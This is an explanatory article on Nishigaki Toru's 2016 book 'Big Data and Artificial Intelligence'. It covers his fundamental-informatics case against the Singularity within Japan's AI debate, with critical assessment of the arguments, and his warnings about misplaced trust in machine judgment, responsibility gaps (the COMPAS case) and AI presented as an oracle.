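# Nishigaki Toru's "Big Data and Artificial Intelligence" (2016) and its case against the singularity

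## What is the book, and where did it stand in Japan's AI debate?

*ビッグデータと人工知能* ("Big Data and Artificial Intelligence") is a 2016 book by the Japanese information scientist Nishigaki Toru. In it, he rejects the forecast that machines will overtake human intelligence and warns against treating their output as authoritative. He argues from fundamental informatics (基礎情報学), his own theory, which starts from what is meaningful to a living thing.

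The Singularity is the predicted point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence and change becomes explosive. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who made the idea famous, expects it in about 2045. Nishigaki's book appeared in Chuko Shinsho, Chuo Koron's series of small paperbacks for general readers, and it entered a crowded market. The compilers of a report from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications remarked on the very large number of recent books about AI and robots, and could introduce only some of those from 2014 to 2017.

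### The author

Nishigaki, born in Tokyo in 1948, came to the subject as an engineer. He studied mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo and joined Hitachi, where he worked on a mathematical model of a mainframe's operating system. In *To the Future of People and Information Technology*, a discussion that the Japan Science and Technology Agency published around 2017, he recalled arriving at Stanford University in 1980, when expert systems were in fashion. These programs applied rules collected from specialists, and their builders hoped they would stand in for lawyers and doctors. Stanford also had a lively school of research on the social effects of technology, which led him to consider the social effects of his own work.

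Back in Japan, he worked for a time on the fifth-generation computer, a large national AI project of the 1980s. Factory work damaged his health, and late in the decade he moved to a university post. The AI boom collapsed soon afterwards. Nishigaki told JST that Japan's effort had failed mainly because its engineers thought too little about what AI meant and how it would affect society. This is the view of one participant some thirty years later, but it explains why he was suspicious of the next boom.

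By then he had long been writing about AI. Nishigaki (1990), *秘術としてのAI思考* ("AI Thinking as a Secret Art"), set AI beside much older forms of knowledge. He held chairs at Meiji University, the University of Tokyo and Tokyo Keizai University, according to the biographical note for Nishigaki (2026), *AI人類学* ("AI Anthropology"), his recent book on generative AI. In 2000 he helped found a graduate school at the University of Tokyo that combined the liberal arts with computer engineering, and he developed fundamental informatics there.

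### The third AI boom

Japanese writers refer to the waves of enthusiasm for AI by number. The philosopher Suzuki Takayuki (2023) starts the first with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the American meeting that gave the field its name. The second is the expert-systems boom that Nishigaki joined. In January 2016, the economist Konishi (2016) wrote in *What is Needed for AI Literacy?* that the third began in 2013 and that its core technologies were data mining (the exploratory analysis of big data) and deep learning.

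"Big data" referred to the enormous records of people's searches, purchases and clicks on advertisements, and of sensor readings. Machine learning put these records to use. Instead of writing rules, as in an expert system, the programmer supplies examples and a procedure for adjusting the program. To recognise cats in photographs, for example, the program uses a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the brightness of the pixels into a score. The procedure compares the score with the correct label, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over the whole collection of photographs until there are few errors.

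Deep learning is machine learning with a network of many layers, each of which takes the output of the layer below as its input. Before it, engineers usually had to decide which features of an image mattered. A deep network learns the features during training, with lower layers typically coming to respond to edges and higher ones to shapes and whole objects. Dentsu-ho's *The Grand Hypothesis of "Singularity"* (2015) reported a Tokyo talk in which Yamakawa Hiroshi, then director of an AI laboratory at the internet company Dwango, explained why deep learning had caused excitement. He said computers had long been good at "adult" tasks such as calculation and handling symbols but bad at the seeing and moving that small children manage, and deep learning had made progress on those childhood skills possible.

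In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one. Go has far too many possible continuations for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo combined search with deep networks that picked out promising moves and judged positions. *AI白書 2017* (2017), a white paper from IPA, a government agency for information technology, says people had thought a computer was more than ten years away from beating a professional. According to the white paper, deep learning set off the AI boom and the Go result sped it up.

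Funding and press attention followed. By June 2016, Onishi (2016), in *AIとヘルスケア* ("AI and Healthcare"), reported that the national research institute RIKEN was about to open an AI centre, and that eight companies, including Toyota and Dwango, were paying for AI courses at the University of Tokyo. The economist Yamamoto Isamu (2019), in *本書の問題意識と概要*, the opening chapter of a book on the economics of AI, searched the morning edition of the business newspaper *Nikkei* for the Japanese term for artificial intelligence and found 107 articles in 2014, 1,096 in 2016 and 2,199 in 2018. Academic work on AI's economic effects grew much more slowly, from 337 papers on Google Scholar for 2014 to 528 for 2016. Yamamoto suggested that this was partly because AI was not yet used widely enough to give researchers much to measure. The public debate of 2016 was therefore based more on expectation than on experience.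 That July, Kumon and Hagi (2016), in *AIをどう見るか* ("How to View AI"), described it as a mixture of great hopes for deep learning and fear of lost office jobs and of the Singularity.

### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 a machine will have human-level intelligence and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. He expects the Singularity to follow in 2045. An abridged Japanese edition of his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in April 2016, a month after AlphaGo's victory.

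The dates come from extrapolation. *AIの進化と事業リスク* ("The Evolution of AI and Business Risk"), an article from Kanagawa University, summarizes the argument that if semiconductors keep progressing geometrically, machine intelligence will at some point pass the human level. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every eighteen months, it doubles twenty times in thirty years, a roughly millionfold increase.

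Fast hardware does not by itself produce a mind, so Kurzweil proposes copying the brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, work out what each region computes, and write programs that do the same on faster machines. Decades of measurements supported his forecast of faster hardware, but in 2016 his forecast about copying the brain had no such record and rested only on the expectation that neuroscience would advance at a similar pace.

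The event is a "singularity" because of what happens once machines are more intelligent than people. They take over the advance of science and technology, progress accelerates sharply, and problems that had looked hopeless are solved within a few years. In *編集にあたって*, his editorial for a special issue of the Information Processing Society of Japan's magazine, the computer scientist Tsukamoto (2015) thought most people's daydreams left this step out. He held that it was bound to follow if machines could become more intelligent than people.

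That inference is too quick. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the English version of a paper Takahashi published in Japan in 2018, points to limits that intelligence does not remove. To improve its hardware, a machine must test new physical effects by experiment, which takes time however intelligent the machine is. For many problems, the computation needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so a huge increase in computing power brings only a small gain in what a machine can predict. These limits do not keep machines below the human level, but they mean that an intelligence explosion has to be argued for separately from machines overtaking humans.

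### The Japanese positions

The most energetic advocate of the forecast in Japan was Matsuda Takuya, an astrophysicist from Kobe University, whose 2012 book introduced the phrase "the 2045 problem" to the country. Matsuda (2014), in *来たるべきシンギュラリティと超知能の驚異と脅威* ("Wonder and Horror of Coming Technological Singularity and Superintelligence"), surveyed the field for the same special issue that Tsukamoto introduced. He defined the Singularity as the point when the capacity of AI surpasses the intellectual capacity of all humanity combined, and he called such an AI a superintelligence.

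Matsuda also saw it as a matter of national survival. Speaking at a "Singularity Summit" in Tokyo in September 2015, he put research investment in the United States, Europe and Japan at a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1, and predicted that countries left behind would sink to the level of developing nations. According to Dentsu-ho, the news magazine of the advertising agency Dentsu, the economy ministry co-hosted the summit and more than 600 people came.

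In 2013, Yamakawa and two colleagues, Ichisugi Yuji and Matsuo Yutaka, started a study group on what they called whole-brain architecture. They planned to build machine-learning modules that correspond to different regions of the brain and connect them according to the brain's own layout. This requires less knowledge of the brain than Kurzweil's route does, since the engineer copies the arrangement of the parts and trains the parts on data. Dentsu-ho also listed Yamakawa and Matsuo among the visiting researchers at the national AI research centre that opened in May 2015.

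Yamakawa's picture of the Singularity was milder than Matsuda's. In Dentsu-ho's *When artificial intelligence surpasses humanity, what will happen?*, an interview first published in Japanese as *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか?* (2015), he described it as an era lasting several years or even decades. He hoped for a "soft Singularity" that people would notice only once it was over. Under his programme's approach, the first general AI would be modelled on the brain and should therefore resemble a human mind, but he conceded that nothing guarantees the resemblance will last once such systems begin designing their successors.

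Matsuo, the best-known Japanese specialist in deep learning, asked in the title of a popular book in 2015 whether AI would surpass human beings. The book won a jury prize in Japan's business book awards for 2016, according to the Malaysian bookseller Popular. Matsuo conceded in it that an AI beyond human abilities might differ from human intelligence, but insisted that it would still be intelligence. That directly challenges arguments like Nishigaki's, which start from the difference between people and machines. Matsuo's immediate concern was industry, and in NIRA's *人工知能の近未来* (2015) ("The Near Future of Artificial Intelligence"), a collection of short expert opinions from a Tokyo think tank, he argued that Japan could still win the race to develop AI.

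Others worked on the consequences without settling the date. Hori (2015), in *How should we advance the research and development of AI*, explicitly declined to discuss whether the Singularity was possible and tried to set out design principles for AI research. Arai Noriko, a mathematician at the National Institute of Informatics, wrote in the NIRA collection about robots replacing white-collar workers, which could happen without superintelligence. The next year, Arai, Yanagawa and Ouchi (2016), in *AI時代の人間の強み・経営のあり方* ("Human Strengths and Management in the Age of AI"), told managers that AI has definite limits because people must first specify what counts as a right answer, and the system then needs a great deal of data to learn it. The economist Inoue Tomohiro joined Matsuda on a panel for Dentsu-ho's *What is the world's new common sense, "Singularity"?* (2017). By then the magazine was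 introducing the Singularity to business readers mainly as a habit of "exponential thinking", and AI overtaking humans was only one element.

The boldest dissent before Nishigaki's book came from Gunji Pegio-Yukio, a theorist at Waseda University. In *シンギュラリティ*, an essay subtitled "unmoved" for the information processing magazine, Gunji (2015) argued that a machine can beat a person, or take a person's job, only where one scale of value applies to both. Gunji called this sort of work "vertical" computation, the repetition of operations toward a single standard. Feeling and meaning run "horizontally", across values that nobody can rank. For example, two people eating the same grilled saury taste it differently, but neither tastes it better.

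He then tried to find the horizontal part inside the brain. In a common model, the brain works by Bayesian inference, starting with a spread of prior hypotheses and revising it as data comes in. Gunji compared this to a climber who finds the way up by feeling only the slope underfoot. This works for a single stimulus, but a stream of stimuli makes a landscape with many peaks, and the climber can get stuck on a low one. The Italian physicist F. T. Arecchi had proposed that the brain escapes by running the inference backwards, from the revised hypotheses to new starting ones, and that it needs quantum effects to do so because no algorithm can. Gunji thought a machine could do it by switching to an alternative interpretation of the data and combining the two. But there are many ways to make the switch, so any program that does so is one model among many, a metaphor for a person's judgement rather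 than a replacement for it.

This argument has some force as a defence of individual experience, but much less against the forecast that Matsuda and Tsukamoto described. Their forecast is about solving problems, and a proof or a game of Go can be judged by a common standard. A machine can transform science without being able to taste fish. Gunji partly conceded this, since he expected intelligent robots to enter society and interfere with it. He replied that living things have always had to cope with intrusions from outside.

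Scepticism of various kinds continued after 2016. The University of Tokyo professor Sakai Kuniyoshi called the fear that AI would take human jobs at the Singularity an "unwarranted concern" in a 2017 conversation with the shogi champion Habu Yoshiharu, summarised in FPCJ's *AI and Humans* (2017). The AI researcher Nakashima (2018) stated his position in his title, *AI は加速するが特異点はやって来ない* ("AI will accelerate, but the Singularity will not come").

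Takahashi included the strongest form of such doubt among his possible futures as the "upper-bound scenario", in which machines designed by humans hit a fundamental limit below the human level and never learn to operate without human instructions. Nishigaki's position fits this scenario. Takahashi objected that physics does not forbid human-level machines, provided that a system computationally identical to the brain's connections would have identical abilities. Nishigaki does not accept that condition, because he holds that a living thing and a computer are different kinds of system.

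### Reception

Reviews of the 2016 book are hard to find, and the clearest sign of its scholarly use is a 2018 paper by Ishida Kaori, a philosopher at Komazawa Women's University. The paper, *自我の解消* ("The Dissolution of the Self"), is about "Homo Machinalius", her name for a future humanity that has merged with its machines. Ishida had relied on the Singularity uncritically in an earlier paper, and she wanted to correct the impression that she believed in it. She followed Nishigaki because she found his arguments the most precise and persuasive of any critic's. Her bibliography lists the 2016 book and four of his others, including *AI原論* ("Principles of AI", 2018). She does not say which argument comes from which book, so her praise applies to his work as a whole.

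Ishida added her own objection. Computers run on formal logic, and logicians have never achieved their old ambition of creating a language that can express everything unambiguously. Until they do, she concluded, the Singularity is impossible in principle. This objection is weaker than what she took from Nishigaki, since humans have no such language either and a machine could surpass them without one. Unlike Nishigaki, she thought a breakthrough or an unforeseen cause might still bring about Homo Machinalius. In her view, philosophers should think that possibility through, whatever its likelihood.

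The academic reviews that are easy to trace are of Nishigaki's later books. Yamamoto Katsuya reviewed *AI原論* in *Nishigaki, Toru, AI Genron*, published in a Yamaguchi University philosophy journal in March 2019. Yoneyama (2019) reviewed another later book in *Toru NISHIGAKI. The Frontier of Fundamental Informatics*, published in the journal *Socio-Informatics*.

Editors sought Nishigaki out as a sober voice. Hitachi, his former employer, ran a series of interviews with him, and the introduction to *AIの真の可能性を見極めよ* ("Discern the True Potential of AI") presented him as a calm observer of the frenzy over AlphaGo and 2045. In the JST discussion he mentioned his 2014 book on justice in a networked society but not the 2016 one. He did discuss the Singularity there, and began by saying that the debate would stay confused until the participants considered each speaker's standpoint, because values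 come from social systems and cultures as well as from individuals.

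## Why does Nishigaki deny that machines can overtake the human mind?

Nishigaki's advice to consider each speaker's standpoint follows from his theory, fundamental informatics, which holds that every description of the world belongs to an observer and that only living things can be observers. *The Range of Fundamental Informatics*, a University of Tokyo paper by Nishigaki whose newest references are from 2012, briefly explains the theory. He used it to argue against the Singularity in the 2016 book and developed the case further in *AI原論* (2018), which Yamamoto Katsuya summarised chapter by chapter in his review.

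### Information and living things

When Nishigaki asked graduate students what information is and how to measure it, he got muddled answers. He traces this to the work of Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded the mathematical theory of communication in the 1940s. Shannon measured a message by its improbability. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. Engineers can use this to work out how much capacity a line needs, but it doesn't measure what the message means. A page of random letters scores higher than a page of a novel because its next letter is harder to guess. Shannon knew that he had left meaning out, but later writers still applied his scheme to conversation, as if meaning passed unchanged from speaker to listener.

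Nishigaki defines information as whatever produces meaning for a living thing, and meaning as value to that thing. When an animal chooses an action that proves useful, the choice becomes part of what he calls its structure of meaning. That structure guides the animal's next choice, and the result changes the structure again.

He took this circular picture from the theory of autopoiesis, which the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed in the early 1970s. *The Minary Primitive of Computational Autopoiesis* (Connor and Defant, 2026) quotes Maturana and Varela's definition, which requires a system's components to keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them and to mark the system off as a unit in space. A cell meets both conditions, since its enzymes help build the membrane, which holds them together so that they can go on building. A car factory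 is "allopoietic" because it produces cars rather than more factories.

Nishigaki calls an autopoietic system closed because outside stimuli do not dictate its response, even though a cell, for example, takes in food. Maturana came to this idea when he shone light into pigeons' eyes and found no clear correlation between the wavelength and the pattern of activity in the retina. He concluded that the bird's nervous system works from its own past experience. Hashimoto (2011) calls such systems "informationally closed" in *Autopoiesis, Observation and Informatics*, a study of the theory's development in Japan. Nishigaki thinks people are closed in this sense too, since each person builds a picture of the world from within and can never step outside it to compare it with the world itself.

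Nishigaki distinguishes three kinds of information. Life information is the change that a stimulus makes inside a living thing, such as the impression a poem leaves on a particular reader. If the reader puts that impression into words, it becomes social information, which uses symbols that other people share. If the reader then emails the words to a friend, the software handles them as mechanical information, by rules unrelated to their meaning, as an ancient scribe did when copying out letters.

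For Nishigaki, social information is life information with symbols added, and mechanical information is social information whose meaning has dropped into the background. All information is therefore life information. An email, for example, has meaning again when its recipient reads it. Nishigaki complains that readers matched the three kinds to DNA, the mass media and digital data, which he calls an elementary mistake. He also expected AI programs to rework and multiply symbols until they confronted people with entirely new meanings. Under his theory, a machine's output can therefore be new and valuable to people, but it cannot mean anything to the machine.

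### Who sets the rules?

In the same paper, Nishigaki classes living things as autonomous, because they set their own rules of operation, and computers as heteronomous, because somebody else sets their rules. Programs that learn are the obvious difficulty for this distinction, because no programmer writes the weights a network uses to recognise a cat, and often no one can predict what the trained network will do.

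Nishigaki replies that the programmer still supplied both the initial rule and the rule for changing it. Suppose a machine with settings w receives an input x. It produces the output f(x, w) and then replaces w with g(x, w). Anyone who has f, g, the first settings and a full record of the inputs can calculate every later output. Programmers do this when they rerun a program to find a bug.

Nishigaki says a living thing has no such fixed g. Its behaviour depends on its past inputs and past ways of operating, and an observer cannot know how. He took the idea from Heinz von Foerster, a founder of second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system under study. A pet will probably eat its favourite food, but one day it may refuse, and its owner can only guess why. In 2018 Nishigaki turned this idea into a test with two levels. A living thing changes its rules, and it also changes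 the "meta-rules" that govern those changes, in a way that no outsider can follow. Yamamoto found this definition convincing and agreed that any programmed AI fails the test.

The extra level does less to separate living things from machines than it seems to, because a programmer can write a program that revises its own learning procedure, and another that revises the revisions. However many levels there are, an observer can treat them all as part of the machine's settings, governed by one fixed rule. The test therefore depends entirely on its last clause, that no outsider can know how a living thing's rules change. A neuroscientist might object that a brain is also in some physical state at each moment, and that it moves to the next state according to laws no organism wrote.

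Nishigaki argues that this objection assumes that someone can view the world from outside, which nobody can. In 2018 he called this assumption naive realism, the belief that people live in a world that exists objectively, regardless of who observes it. He sided with the tradition since Kant, which holds that the world can be known only in relation to a knower. On this view, brain science studies the mind from outside and captures only one side of it.

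This answer weakens his own argument. If nobody can fully describe a living thing from outside, nobody can establish from outside that it follows no fixed rule, since failing to find a rule does not show that there is none. His theory also makes autonomy depend on the observer. In his example of a company meeting, employees may think whatever they like, but their colleagues ignore remarks that are off the subject. The employees are autonomous from their own viewpoint, but from the company's they operate under rules set from outside. Nishigaki could say that a computer has no viewpoint of its own, but that claim is what is in dispute.

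### The argument in steps

His case against machines overtaking the human mind comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every machine follows rules set from outside, including the rules by which it learns.
2. Only a system that makes itself creates meaning, and no system whose rules come from outside makes itself.
3. An intelligence that surpassed the human mind would have to create meaning.
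4. Therefore no machine can surpass the human mind.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the third is doubtful. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any accountant, although it doesn't understand numbers. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence How Algorithms Communicate without Understanding*, the sociologist Elena Esposito argues more broadly that systems like ChatGPT do well without human-like intelligence, because users make their own information from the outputs. This is close to Nishigaki's account of mechanical information. One can accept everything Nishigaki says about meaning, as one can accept Gunji's defence of individual experience, and still expect machines to transform science, with people supplying the meaning.

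Nishigaki can answer with the question he raises at the start of *AI原論*, whether knowledge is for staying alive or for reaching absolute truth. A machine does well only by some standard, and standards come from creatures that care about something. This is a serious argument against strong AI, the idea that a machine could have a mind. It is a much weaker reason to expect machines to fall short in ability, because a machine can beat people by a standard that people set, as one beat Lee Sedol at Go.

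### Cats and yellowtail

Nishigaki's best-known example (2018) is a large network that Google researchers trained to find regularities in unlabelled images. Part of the network came to respond to cats, and enthusiasts concluded that AI had begun to learn the concepts of human society by itself. Nishigaki thought the network had only sorted patterns in a way that happened to match a human category.

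He contrasted this with the fish counter of a Japanese supermarket, where *hamachi* means farmed yellowtail and *buri* means wild yellowtail. The two are the same species, and the distinction comes from how people raise, catch, sell and eat the fish rather than from their looks, so someone who knows only what yellowtail look like does not yet have either concept.

The example shows that some concepts can't be learned from pictures alone, but a person who had only photographs would have the same problem. An engineer could also give the network the place of origin, the price and the season, and it might then sort the fish without error. Nishigaki could answer that it would only be matching a larger pattern, because whether a fish is farmed makes no difference to the network's own life. He would have a point about what it means to have a concept, but the network would still label the fish correctly.

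Nishigaki's account of human recognition makes it harder to distinguish from machine recognition. In the paper from about 2012, he used the philosopher Michael Polanyi's theory of tacit knowledge to explain how meaning arises. To recognise a face, people take in the eyes, nose and mouth but attend to the whole face, often without being able to describe the details they relied on. Deep networks also combine small features into larger ones that no programmer listed. In Polanyi's theory, the person must also understand the whole, and Nishigaki would deny that a network does. But the sorting itself does not reveal this difference, so the cat experiment cannot show whether the network understands what it sorts.

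### Can software make itself?

Without autopoiesis, little would separate people from machines. *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま* ("Between the Sameness and Difference of Humans and Machines"), a book chapter that draws on fundamental informatics, compares the two feature by feature. Computers reason logically and copy their data as backups, refrigerators keep their internal state steady, spam filters learn, and neural networks imitate neurons. People and machines are both "autonomous", though in different senses. Of the features compared, autopoiesis is the only one that the chapter says belongs to people and to no machine.

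Connor and Defant dispute this with Minary, which they offer as a candidate for the first provably autopoietic building block in software. In Minary, a fixed group of "perspectives" responds to signals on a range of topics, only some of which come up in each round. A perspective's response on a topic is the signal, minus a fixed number for its competence, plus a running correction. After each round, the program updates only the corrections for the topics that came up, moving each one a small step towards the difference between the group's average response and the perspective's own. All the perspectives receive the same signals, so the signals cancel out of this difference, and the corrections depend only on the competences, earlier corrections and which topics came up. Connor and Defant prove that the corrections settle into a stable statistical pattern, and argue that the system is closed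 in its organisation but open to its surroundings.

However, the proof is about stability. The perspectives, their competences and the updating rule are fixed at the start. The program produces new numbers but not the parts that calculate them, so it does not meet the definition that Connor and Defant quote. They also class artificial neural networks as allopoietic, because an external objective shapes them, so they agree with Nishigaki about the systems behind today's AI.

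Horibe and Yoshida (2024) make another proposal in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*. They observe that researchers usually build motives such as "novelty is good" into their artificial agents, so the agents' goals are not fully their own. They would instead give an agent a network with memory and reward it for keeping its internal state within a safe range, as an animal must to stay alive. They hypothesize that curiosity and an internal model of the world would emerge from this one need. They have not yet tested the full design.

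Nishigaki could object that an engineer chooses the safe range and the learning rule. But evolution likewise set an animal's need for food. If evolution's rules leave an animal autonomous, it is unclear why an engineer's rules must make a machine heteronomous. His best answer is that an animal's needs serve a body that the animal itself produces, whereas a simulated agent "dies" when a number crosses a threshold.

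That answer rules out ordinary software but not every artefact. Horibe and Yoshida's review of computational models of autopoiesis covers synthetic biology research that goes back to the chemoton, Tibor Gánti's theoretical model of a minimal chemical cell. If chemists built a cell that maintained itself, it would be both artificial and autopoietic. Nishigaki would have to count it as alive or give up the claim that nothing people make can create meaning. If he counts it as alive, "machine" means "artefact that does not make itself", and the claim is true by definition.

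### Absolute knowledge

Two of the 2018 arguments concern how superhuman AI might come about. The first is against Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain. Nishigaki thought Kurzweil had confused two possible aims of AI, imitating human knowledge and reaching universal truth. The human brain is imperfect, so a copy of it would be too, and could hardly provide absolute knowledge.

But Kurzweil's forecast requires only that a machine do better than people. A faithful copy of one good mathematician, running a thousand times faster, would still make mistakes, but it would do a year's work in under nine hours. Nishigaki's own theory also counts against his standard. In the paper from about 2012, he called even scientific knowledge "quasi-objective", because scientists judge a claim by what their discipline already accepts. If people have no absolute knowledge, a machine does not need it to overtake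 them.

Nishigaki's claim that brain science captures only one side of the mind is a better objection. In the chapter on humans and machines, he makes a related criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared neurons that peak at about 200 cycles per second with processors that run at about two billion. The comparison assumes that neurons and processors do the same kind of work. If they don't, a fast copy of the brain's circuits might have no mind, but it could still do the mathematics if it reproduced the brain's behaviour.

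In his second argument, Nishigaki denied that a network of special-purpose AIs linked through the cloud would exceed human intelligence. He reasoned that people describe how the network operates and that nothing guarantees it will reach absolute knowledge. Some people expect a general intelligence to emerge from such a network, and he conceded that it might come closer to strong AI than anything else.

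Nothing guarantees this for a university either. A whole can also lack the limits of its parts, as a living cell does when it is made of molecules that are not alive. Nishigaki had discussed a simulation by the information philosopher Nishikawa Asaki, in which equal, closed units exchanged views until one of them took on a central role, like a brain. He warned against drawing firm conclusions from such an abstract model. Still, it shows that linked programs can develop an organisation that nobody assigned to them. He can reply that anyone could rerun the simulation and get the same result, whereas a cell makes itself. But then the argument about networks adds nothing to his general claim that machines are heteronomous.

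### The wholly new

Another argument from 2018 draws on the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who distinguished two kinds of possibility. When someone rolls a die, the result is uncertain, but the six possible outcomes are fixed in advance. Meillassoux held that the world can also produce things outside any fixed set of outcomes, including new laws of nature. Nishigaki thought machines deal only with the first kind, because they calculate answers from a probability model of past data. Living things must also survive in situations that none has met before, in a time that cannot be repeated. He gave the origin of life as an example of something wholly new.

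This argument identifies a weakness of statistical learning, which is least reliable where new cases differ most from the training data. But a result can be new and still come from existing possibilities. A new proof may follow from old axioms, and a new molecule is an arrangement of known atoms. Machines can also gather new data by experiment and try actions that are not in their records. To meet Nishigaki's standard, they would have to cope with events outside all existing possibilities. Nobody knows whether people can do that, and the many extinct species suggest that living things often cannot. Nishigaki can answer that life as a whole has survived every upheaval so far, but its survival over billions of years of evolution is weak evidence of how one human mind compares with one machine.

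The borrowing is also awkward because Meillassoux wanted to show that people can speak of the world as it is apart from any observer. Nishigaki concluded that Meillassoux's philosophy could not by itself support AI research and returned to the tradition that ties knowledge to a knower.

### A creator, the logos and a chosen people

In 2018 Nishigaki traced the popularity of the singularity forecast to monotheism, by which he meant Christianity and its roots in ancient Judaism. He identified three ideas behind transhumanism, the movement that hopes to use technology to carry humanity beyond its biological limits: a single God created the universe according to a plan; the plan is written in the logos, or divine reason, so correct inference leads to truth; and a chosen few can read the plan and bring about justice. In his account, the doctrine of the Trinity narrowed the gap between God and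 human beings, the Enlightenment turned salvation into progress, and Calvinism made worldly success a sign of God's favour. On this view, the Singularity offers a new story of salvation in which successful technologists are the chosen few.

The parallel with salvation is suggestive, but Nishigaki's historical account is very broad. He also pointed to the number of leading computer scientists with Jewish backgrounds, including Kurzweil and Google's founders. Their ancestry is not evidence of what they believe, let alone of whether their forecasts are right.

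Japan is a difficult case for the thesis because Matsuda and Yamakawa took up the Singularity in a country without a monotheist tradition. The chapter on humans and machines finds a desire for artificial life in both the West and Japan. In the West, people see making life as trespassing on God's work, as in *Frankenstein*, though reverence for God also inspired them to imitate creation. In Japan, people see spirit in many kinds of things and welcome friendly robots such as Astro Boy. Nishigaki could reply that the main ideas of AI came from the West and that the Japanese imported the forecast along with them. The chapter also traces the technology's origins to the West.

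Even a perfect history of the belief would not show that it is false. Johannes Kepler, for example, was looking for God's design in the planets when he found that their orbits are ellipses. The thesis can still explain why people might trust the forecast more than its evidence warrants, and why they might treat a machine's answers as if they came from a god.

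## What did he fear from trust in machine judgment, and what did he propose instead?

Nishigaki's warning about trusting machines does not depend on his case against the Singularity, because even a program with no mind can do harm if people trust its output more than its reliability warrants. The subtitle of the 2016 book, *可能性と罠を見極める* ("Discerning the Possibilities and the Traps"), reflects his view that statistical AI was useful and his expectation that people would misread it.

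### From correlation to advice

Much of the early enthusiasm for big data came from the belief, argued by Cukier and Mayer-Schoenberger in *The Rise of Big Data*, that people can learn things from a large body of information that they could never learn from a smaller one. They advised analysts to use every record rather than a sample, to tolerate messy records because quantity makes up for quality, and to accept correlations instead of searching for causes. For example, a shop that finds two products selling together can put them on the same shelf without knowing why customers buy both.

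In the 2016 book, Nishigaki was wary of giving up quality for quantity and causes for correlations. A correlation is enough for prediction while conditions stay the same, but it can mislead anyone who acts on it. Changing one of two correlated things changes the other only if the first causes the second.

The Japanese public broadcaster NHK provided an example in July 2017, the year after the book came out, with a programme called *AIに聞いてみた* ("We Asked AI"). According to NLI Research Institute (2018), the system analysed seven million pieces of data on population, medical care and consumption, and one resulting message was that people in their forties living alone would ruin Japan. Suicides, for instance, rose when the share of such people rose. The institute's columnist cautioned that a correlation does not necessarily show a cause. A recession could raise both figures if people lost their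 jobs and their marriages broke down, and in that case finding flatmates for middle-aged people would not prevent suicides. An economist who gave the same advice would have to explain the reasoning, but the programme could present it as what the AI had found.

Individual errors are hard to spot for a similar reason. A system that is right 99 times in 100 makes 10,000 mistakes in a million decisions. The people affected can't tell from the output whether the decision about them is wrong, and if it comes with no reason, they have nothing to dispute.

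### Who answers for a score?

Nishigaki worked out the consequences for responsibility in *AI原論* (2018). According to Yamamoto, he considered compatibilism, the view that people are responsible for an act if they could have chosen otherwise. A computer follows its algorithm and has no such choice, so nobody can hold it responsible. But a person dealing with AI through a network may not know whether a human or a program is replying, and an investor who loses money can claim to have followed the machine's instructions. Nishigaki expected people to find this excuse tempting. He worried even more about decisions in which nobody can separate the human contribution from the machine's, because the idea of responsibility might then collapse.

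Yamamoto added that the people who run such systems would come to use them to avoid blame, and he mentioned credit scores and predictions of reoffending as existing uses. A US court case, decided in the same year as Nishigaki's first book on big data, shows how this can happen without anyone being dishonest.

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that uses a defendant's record and answers to a questionnaire to estimate the risk of reoffending. The program rated Loomis a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. COMPAS's maker treated the formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the facts that went into the report but not how much weight each one carried. He appealed, and in July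 2016 the state's supreme court upheld the sentence. The judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The supreme court allowed judges to keep considering such scores, with written warnings attached, as long as the score did not determine the sentence.

The company can say that it supplied an estimate based on a group of past offenders and sentenced nobody. The judge can say that the score was one consideration among several. The police and courts whose records the program relied on made no decision about Loomis. All of this may be true, but it leaves him with nobody who can explain why he was rated a high risk. Perhaps even the judge could not say how many months, if any, the score added to his sentence.

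However, people can be held responsible for a machine that cannot bear responsibility itself. The law holds carmakers liable for faulty brakes, even though cars have no free will. The Wisconsin court could have required the company to disclose its formula, or barred the score from sentencing. Nishigaki identified a gap that institutions leave open but can at least partly close. Narisako (2026), a technology blogger, reports that Japan's economy ministry published guidance in April 2026 on civil liability when people use AI, with self-driving robots among its examples. Narisako also reports that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Such a record can establish which output an official saw but not how far it swayed the official, so it does not solve the problem of entangled decisions.

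### The machine as oracle

In 2018 Nishigaki added deliberate manipulation to the dangers of mistakes and evasion. This fear follows from his thesis that the Singularity is a new story of salvation. A machine remains a machine, and its owners can secretly manipulate it. If they present it as a thinking subject and persuade the public to receive its output like an oracle from a god, he wrote, the result would be a skilful form of religious rule for the twenty-first century. He thought society was splitting into a few winners and a great many poor people, and that the poor were the most likely to seek comfort in the story. The few could satisfy their wish to dominate, and nobody would hold them to account for the harm.

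He also feared that AI would become a cover for racial discrimination, since a program can sort and label people efficiently. Dominique Chen, an entrepreneur who took part in the JST discussion with Nishigaki, gave the example of a 2016 paper by two researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University on detecting criminality from photographs of faces. American data scientists replied that the human process of identifying criminals already contains social and racial biases, which the AI would magnify. Because a program trained on a prejudiced police officer's arrests appears neutral, its judgments are harder to challenge than the officer's own.

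Unlike the warning about errors, the oracle warning still applies when a system becomes more accurate. People trust a system more when it is right almost all the time, and its owners could exploit that trust in the few cases that matter to them. But they would need to hide the manipulation and stop people from comparing the output with other sources. That is easier in a court or a benefits office, where one system handles every case, than in a market where users can put the same question to several companies' products. Yamamoto thought the harm could also occur without deliberate manipulation, because people might mistake a biased output for an oracle even if nobody encouraged them to.

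### Amplifiers and collective knowledge

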